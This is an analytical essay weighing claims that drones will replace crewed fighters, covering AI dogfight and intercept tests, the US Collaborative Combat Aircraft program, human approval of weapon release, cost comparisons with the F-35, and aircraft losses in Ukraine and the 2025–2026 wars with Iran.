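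Officials have kept the dogfight's score secret. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the program for DARPA, said the AI had "performed well" but that gaps remained between simulation and real flight.

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode for an hour in the AI-controlled X-62A while it fought another crewed F-16. *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes turns at five times the force of gravity, with the jets within 1,000 feet of each other. Kendall said after landing that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he promised that people would always oversee it. The story also reports that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but it includes no scores.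 The ride showed Kendall's confidence in the AI but is only weak evidence of its combat skill. Weeks earlier, Col. James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, had pointed out that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning software for safety-critical aircraft controls.

In April 2026, the AI began to work with a real sensor. Earlier tests had fed it simulated data about its target, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In these tests, an infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a live T-38, a training jet, and the AI used that track to steer into a position to attack. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights. This is the best public evidence so far against Holmes's doubt about missing information, but it covers only a small part of the problem, since the AI faced a single known target on a test range.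 Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the Air Force will next add a radar and modern data links.

Lockheed Martin presents the same software as an aid to pilots, who could hand complex tasks to it. Army Recognition suggests that missile-evasion software from the X-62A could be added to existing fighters as an optional assistant. Better AI therefore improves crewed fighters as well as the drones meant to replace them, a point missing from Musk's slogans.

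### Long range and live missiles

Modern fighter pilots usually try to win with missiles before they can see each other. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI program called Centaur on a Gripen E, a Swedish crewed fighter, in three practice fights beyond visual range. The last was against a real Gripen D. Centaur used the jet's own sensor data, maneuvered for a shot and cued the pilot to fire. The shots were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board throughout.

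Turkey and Australia then fired real missiles from uncrewed jets. In late November 2025, a Kizilelma, built by the Turkish company Baykar, used its own radar to track a jet-powered target drone off the Black Sea coast and destroyed the drone with a radar-guided missile. It is unclear from public accounts who authorized the shot and how much of the decision was automated.

The Australian test is clearer. On 8 December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone over the Woomera range with an AIM-120, the standard American long-range air-to-air missile. The crew of an F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and passed on the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator on an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, gave permission to fire. The MQ-28 carried and launched the missile, but people made most of the decisions. The targets in both tests were drones that did not shoot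 back.

### The American combat drones

The Air Force's first two CCAs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. They first flew in August and October 2025, according to Trevithick's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (2026). A YFQ-42A crashed just after takeoff in April 2026, and the type was grounded for about six weeks until it had a software fix. The Air Force still ordered both aircraft into production on 17 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts the initial order at at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, out of an eventual fleet of about 1,000.

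The Air Force has ordered these aircraft before choosing the software that will fly them on missions. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply that software, and the Air Force plans to pick a winner by summer 2027. The order therefore shows that the Air Force trusts the airframes and expects the software to be ready in time, but not that the software works in combat.

The weapons tests are at a similar stage. The Air Force announced in July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 at a "digital target", meaning a simulated one. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A did the same in November. These shots tested the launch and the connection between aircraft and missile, but could not show that a CCA can bring down another aircraft. The YFQ-42A launched its missile from an internal bay, which keeps weapons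 from reflecting radar as they do when hung outside. The YFQ-44A has no bay and carries all its weapons under its wings, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

In July 2026, a Fury drone flew in formation with F-35s during an exercise run from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The F-35 pilots did not control the drone, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*. The flight showed that a Fury can fly safely alongside a crewed stealth fighter, but not that the two can work as a team, with the pilot assigning tasks and the drone carrying them out. Anduril was still working toward that in September, according to Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*.

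In the first such test, in early October, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the maneuvers and performed simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). This was a modest start, since the idea depends on one pilot managing several drones while also fighting.

### The datalink and the decision to fire

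In his 2020 tweet, Musk proposed a fighter that a person flies remotely. He has also proposed one that fights on its own. Each design avoids the other's main weakness.

Signal delay makes it difficult to fly a dogfight remotely. If the signals pass through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, the picture from the aircraft and the pilot's command must each travel up and back down, at least 144,000 kilometers in all. That takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light, even if the pilot reacts instantly. In that time, two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour, as in the X-62A's dogfight, get about 260 meters closer. Satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink, remove most of this delay.

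Jamming is harder to escape. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if a drone is 20 miles from an enemy jammer and 200 miles from a friendly transmitter of the same power, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Narrow beams and rapid frequency changes can make up for much of that, but live video is harder to protect because it needs a lot of radio capacity. In an article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Ichaso warned that advantages in communications are "never absolute nor permanent".

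Autonomous software removes the need for a constant link. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems, told TWZ that such software can carry out a mission with "no remote pilot, no communications, and no GPS". He also said that the company's AI fighter pilot wins 99.9% of its engagements. Tseng is selling the product, and the win rate means little without knowing who the opponents were.

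An aircraft fighting alone must also identify other aircraft. Friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio query, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with broken equipment. Human pilots also misidentify aircraft. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close enough to see two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. Software could be imperfect and still make fewer such mistakes than pilots, but an error in it could recur on every aircraft in the fleet. Musk would exempt attacks on other autonomous drones from human approval, but then a drone would have to determine, perhaps from 50 miles away, that its target had nobody on board.

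CCAs are a compromise in which a nearby pilot sends short instructions, which need far less radio capacity than video, and software does the flying. The Air Force's announcement of the first missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, however, Gen. Dale White said that CCAs can carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". How much the human decides depends on how wide those parameters are. A pilot might approve an attack on one aircraft, or on anything that enters a certain block of sky in the next ten minutes. In either case, jamming would not make a CCA crash, but it could block the approval and leave the drone unable to fire.

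The Pentagon's general policy is looser than the Air Force's rule for CCAs. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it allows autonomous weapons, though most need a review by senior officials. The directive could therefore allow a CCA to keep fighting after it loses contact, if those officials come to trust it to choose targets.

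### What one F-35 would buy

The price of a CCA is classified. But Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that it meets or beats the goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force chart from May 2025 lists each aircraft's combat radius, which is how far it can fly out, fight and still return.

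Weapon loads are harder to compare. The Air Force says the F-35A can carry 18,000 pounds of weapons, but only if some hang outside, where they compromise its stealth. Inside, it can carry four AIM-120 missiles, or two of them and two 2,000-pound bombs. For a CCA, the table lists two AIM-120s, an assumption based on the load usually attributed to the first models. The table's bomb load for a CCA comes from photographs of a Fury that Anduril released in September, which also show two rocket pods.

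| | One F-35A | One CCA | Three CCAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $90 million | under $30 million | under $90 million |
| Combat radius | 670 nautical miles | over 700 | over 700 |
| AIM-120s, if it carries no bombs | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Guided bombs | two of 2,000 lb | two of 500 lb | six of 500 lb |

For the price of one F-35, then, the Air Force can send three CCAs at least as far with 50% more missiles in total, and the enemy has to shoot down three aircraft instead of one. Aboulafia expected range to make drones expensive, but CCAs have that range at a third of the F-35's price, probably because each carries so much less.

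CCAs can't fly some of the F-35's missions. Some deeply buried bunkers can be destroyed with a 2,000-pound bomb but not a 500-pound one, and the F-35A can also drop nuclear bombs. Most importantly, CCAs need someone to direct them. The Air Force's practical choice is therefore whether to accompany one F-35 with a second F-35 or with three CCAs. Two F-35s carry eight AIM-120s. One F-35 with three CCAs carries ten, costs about the same, and puts one pilot at risk instead of two.

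Purchase prices leave out much of the cost of both aircraft. The Air Force licenses the CCA's mission software separately, so the $30 million may not include it. Flying and maintaining F-35s costs far more over the decades than buying them, and CCAs could save money by flying less in peacetime.

A CCA costs about $15 million per missile carried, compared with about $22.5 million for an F-35. On purchase price alone, the CCA is the cheaper way to bring missiles to a fight only if it survives more than two thirds as many combat missions as an F-35. Many CCAs may not last that long if commanders send them where they wouldn't risk a pilot. But this comparison doesn't account for the pilots who could be lost when F-35s are shot down.

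## What recent wars and purchases show

No CCA has flown in combat yet. The closest evidence of how often an enemy would shoot one down comes from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crewed fighters, Reapers and cheap one-way attack drones have all faced serious air defenses. The uncrewed fighter Musk proposed has not been used in either war.

### Ukraine

Russia began its invasion in February 2022 with nearly 350 combat aircraft near Ukraine, which had 147 aging fighters, according to Deptula. The Russian air force spent three days fighting for control of the air, took heavy losses and then switched to supporting troops around Kyiv. The switch gave Ukraine's mostly Soviet-era air defenses time to recover, and in one week they reportedly shot down eight Russian fighters. Russian pilots have since kept their distance, firing cruise missiles or releasing glide bombs, whose wings carry them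 tens of kilometers. By Ukrainian estimates, small explosive drones now cause most casualties near the front.

Some analysts conclude that ground defenses have made fighters marginal. Deptula's article is partly a reply to Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, who in 2022 proposed "air denial", a strategy in which a country keeps a stronger enemy out of its skies without controlling them itself. The war's opening weeks fit their argument well, since a much smaller force with old missiles stopped one of the world's largest air forces. A country that can keep enemy aircraft out cheaply has less reason to buy expensive jets.

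Deptula sees the drones as a symptom of the stalemate, which he blames on the lack of air superiority. He points out that small drones are dense only near the front line, and he argues that the front line exists only because neither side controls the air.

These two readings differ mainly on whether a better air force could have broken the defenses. The war in Ukraine can't settle that, because Russia largely stopped trying after three days. But "marginal" is too strong for the fighters. A Russian jet can release a glide bomb of 500 kilograms or more without crossing the front, while a typical quadcopter carries a few kilograms. An uncrewed jet could presumably drop the same bombs.

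Ukraine's plans also count against Musk's claim. The country has more experience of drone warfare than any other, yet it wants more crewed fighters than it had when the invasion began. In late 2025 it signed letters of intent for 100 to 150 Gripen E fighters from Sweden and up to 100 Rafales from France. Letters of intent are not contracts, and Kyiv was counting largely on foreign money to pay for the jets.

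### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel's 2025 air campaign against Iran showed how effective a well-trained air force could be against a weaker opponent. Between 13 and 24 June, Israel flew about 1,500 sorties, with more than 600 aerial refuelings, and attacked 900 targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that it lost no crewed aircraft to enemy fire or accidents. However, 1,500 sorties are too few to measure a low loss rate precisely. If the true risk had been one loss in every 500 sorties, Israel would have had about a 5% chance of losing no aircraft (0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05).

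Deptula gives much of the credit to the F-35I, the Israeli version of the F-35. These jets flew in first, attacked Iran's air defenses and warned the older F-15s and F-16s of threats. The older jets followed with heavier bomb loads. He writes that Israel could not have succeeded without the F-35's stealth and sensors.

That may be true, but the F-35s had help. Israel had already destroyed several of Iran's Russian-made S-300 missile systems in October 2024, and Deptula says it used F-35Is for that too. According to *Ungentlemanly Robots*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, small explosive drones hit radars and communications sites on the first night, minutes before more than 200 fighters struck. Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden the drones inside Iran months earlier. It is therefore hard to say how much of the crewed jets' safety was due to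 stealth.

Large reusable drones also did more of the bombing than Deptula's emphasis on the F-35 suggests. He reports that fighters made 370 of the strikes and drones made the rest, but he doesn't give the total. Drones made 59% of the strikes if each of the 900 targets counts as one strike, or 75% if each of the roughly 1,500 aimpoints does (a large target may have several). The lower figure is more likely because the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) reports over 500 drone "strikes and interdictions" in Iran, and adding the jets' 370 gives about 900. The Jerusalem Post puts the drones' share at around half.

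The jets probably still delivered most of the firepower. Israel used about 4,300 munitions, so the drones would have had to release more than four in each of their 500 strikes to account for half. An F-15I can also carry up to 18,000 pounds of weapons, far more than any of these drones. The drones' advantage was that they could wait over an area for a missile launcher to appear. An Israeli officer told Ynetnews that by destroying launchers, they "clear the way" for crewed aircraft.

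Shoval (2026), in *Inside the Israeli Air Force's hunt for Iran's launchers*, reports that Israel lost dozens of drones in Iran during its longer campaign of 2026. At least twice, commanders recalled formations heading there because the aircraft were in danger.

### The American campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire in April, although some strikes resumed within weeks. *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) lists 39 American aircraft lost and 10 damaged over 39 days and more than 13,000 sorties. The losses included up to 24 Reaper drones, four F-15E fighters and an A-10, a crewed ground-attack jet. Friendly fire over Kuwait destroyed three of the F-15Es. The damaged aircraft included an F-35A that Iran hit on 19 March.

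The May version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 42 aircraft as lost or damaged. The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft* (2026) identified two errors that explain much of the difference. The Congressional Research Service had left out four Little Bird helicopters that US forces themselves destroyed, and had listed an E-3, a crewed radar aircraft, as damaged when an Iranian strike had destroyed it.

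| | Lost | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, May | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| With the two corrections | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Ellis-Jones, April | 39 | 10 | 49 |

The first row counts an MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, as lost, although its fate is unclear from the list. That leaves a gap of three aircraft. One may be a second rescue helicopter, which The Aviationist suspects was hit during the same mission as the first.

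By 5 October the Congressional Research Service had raised its count to 81. Of the 39 additions, 21 were Reapers and eight were F-15s that returned to service after light damage. The new total can't be used to calculate a loss rate, because it includes months of later fighting for which the Pentagon has not published the number of sorties.

In the 39 days of heavy fighting, there were 39 losses in 13,000 combat flights, or 3.0 per 1,000. The true rate was probably a little lower, because the count of flights stops before the fighting ended. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the command had passed 13,000 by 2 April. At that pace, the total would have reached about 15,000 by the end of the fighting, for a rate of 2.6 per 1,000.

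An average across all aircraft is a poor guide to fighter losses, however. The 13,000 sorties may include flights by tankers and cargo planes, and the military has not broken them down by type. Iran shot down two fighters and attack jets, an F-15E and the A-10. If such jets flew half the sorties, or 6,500, Iran shot down one in every 3,250 flights. For a $100 million fighter, that adds about $31,000 to the cost of each flight, roughly what it costs to fly an F-35 for an hour. Including the three friendly-fire losses raises the figure to $77,000. In this war, at least, losses were too infrequent to make crewed jets a bad buy.

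The Reaper's record looks much worse, but how much worse depends on the measure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, Reapers flew around a dozen orbits over Iran at a time during the heaviest fighting. An orbit is a patrol that drones can take turns flying around the clock. If the Air Force kept up twelve orbits for all 39 days, Reapers spent about 11,000 hours over Iran. At 20 hours per flight, that is about 560 sorties, so 24 losses would be 43 per 1,000 sorties, about 140 times the rate at which Iran shot down crewed jets.

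But a crewed jet might spend only an hour over Iran on each sortie, in which case the Reaper's hourly loss rate would be only about seven times as high. Both ratios rest on guesses about how the aircraft flew, and some of the 24 Reapers were not shot down in flight. Iran hit some on the ground, and an unspecified number of those lost by August had crashed after their datalinks failed, according to an official cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

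The missions were different too. Reapers circled over areas while searching for mobile missile launchers. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew both F-16s and Reapers, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that any aircraft doing this is very vulnerable, with or without a pilot. Commanders may also have sent Reapers to places where they wouldn't send a crew. The raw totals can't show whether drones are easier to shoot down or were given more dangerous missions. A fair comparison would need the number of sorties by aircraft type and mission, and the time each aircraft spent within range of working defenses.

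Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May that the Reaper was perhaps the war's "most valuable player". He said it carried out far more strikes against Iran than any other aircraft, though he wouldn't give the number. This is some of the best evidence for Musk's view, since fighters have traditionally done much of that bombing. It also counts against critics who dismissed drones because the Reaper is slow. But the Reapers flew alongside fighters and bombers that were attacking Iran's air defenses, so their success doesn't show that they could have fought the war alone.

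The rescue of the F-15E crew shot down over Iran gives Musk an even better argument, because a downed drone has no crew to rescue. Two MC-130J transports got stuck at an airstrip in Iran, and US forces destroyed them to keep them out of Iranian hands. They also destroyed the four Little Bird helicopters, which had no way of getting home without the transports. Counting the F-15E, the United States lost seven aircraft after Iran shot down one crewed jet. Reaper drones protected one of the downed crew members by striking men within three kilometers whom US forces considered a threat.

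By August the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its fleet, and the Air Force was trying to buy more. A Pentagon technology office has also asked companies for cheaper drones that could do the same missions. According to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026), the office wrote in its notice that relying on drones and crewed aircraft that each cost more than $30 million is "unsustainable" against layered defenses. The office is objecting to the price of these aircraft, whether or not they have a pilot, and the price ceiling for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is close to $30 million.

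### Aircraft on the ground

Iran did some of its worst damage by hitting aircraft on the ground. In March it damaged five KC-135 tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it hit the base again and wrecked the E-3, in an attack that NDTV reported involved six ballistic missiles and 29 drones. In September Iran struck Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, lightly damaging eight F-15s and tearing a wing off an A-10. The Washington Examiner's *Iranian ballistic missiles hit US aircraft at Jordanian air base* (2026) estimates that Iran fired 20 missiles at the base. Because Iran also used missiles, these attacks are only partly evidence about drones.

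But drones can also carry out strikes alone. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled trucks full of quadcopters close to several Russian air bases and attacked the bombers parked there. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. The short range that Aboulafia mocked hardly matters if someone can drive the quadcopters close to their targets.

Losing tankers also limits the fighters that escape damage, because many can't reach distant targets without refueling. China could destroy far more aircraft on the ground than Iran could. According to a 2023 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Asia Times, the United States and its allies could lose hundreds of aircraft in a war over Taiwan, 90% of them on the ground. An air force can spread its jets among more bases or build concrete shelters, but both cost money, and the enemy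 may find the new bases quickly.

This is a strong argument against relying on a few large bases, but a weaker one for replacing crewed fighters with Reapers or the first CCAs, which also use runways. It supports using weapons that can launch from a truck, such as one-way attack drones, though these can't patrol the sky and come back.

### What air forces are buying

Air forces are still ordering crewed fighters after seeing these wars. In March 2025 the US Air Force gave Boeing the contract for the F-47, a crewed stealth fighter, with a first flight planned for 2028. In October 2026 it told Congress that it needs 1,509 combat-coded fighters (jets assigned to combat units) by 2035. According to *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035* (Scanlon, 2026), F-35s would make up 40% of them, or about 600, and F-47s would replace the F-22s. Congress still has to fund the plan.

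Musk may have argued in private for cuts to crewed fighters, but his months in government don't seem to have shifted purchases from them to drones. He worked for the administration from January to the end of May 2025, and President Trump announced the F-47, a crewed fighter, during that time. In June the administration requested 24 F-35s for the Air Force, half the 48 in earlier plans. Officials said they were putting money into spare parts and upgrades, and the same budget included about $3.5 billion for the F-47. In September the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin settled a contract for 296 more F-35s for the American services and foreign buyers.

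Britain is also buying a crewed fighter, Tempest, which it is developing with Italy and Japan. Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, who leads the Royal Air Force, wrote in November 2026 that it is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". Ryan (2026), in *RAF's Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet*, reports that Tempest should enter service from 2035 and that its designers want it to be able to fly without a pilot too. If it serves for 30 years, the RAF will have crewed fighters until at least 2065. Britain wrongly forecast the end of crewed fighters in 1957, but this time uncrewed jets that can fire air-to-air missiles already exist.

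Britain's defense review treats crewed fighters as central to air defense until AI and autonomous aircraft are capable and reliable enough. In July, the three countries developing Tempest awarded a £4.6 billion contract for the next phase of its design, and Britain has set aside £300 million to develop an autonomous combat aircraft.

These purchases are weak evidence that crewed fighters are the best choice. A fighter takes a decade or more to develop, so a jet that arrives in 2035 reflects decisions made years earlier. Canceling it could eliminate thousands of jobs, so the companies and politicians who would suffer have reason to resist. Many of the officers who advise on these purchases also spent their careers in fighters. Even an air force that partly believed Musk might keep buying crewed jets as insurance, because it could retire them early if he was right but could not build a fleet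 quickly if he was wrong.

Because of the same biases, support for drones is more informative when it comes from people with a stake in crewed fighters. Wilsbach, a career fighter pilot, praised an aircraft that his service had wanted to retire. Smyth, a former Harrier pilot, had little to gain from predicting the end of his own profession. Neither wants to stop buying crewed fighters now.
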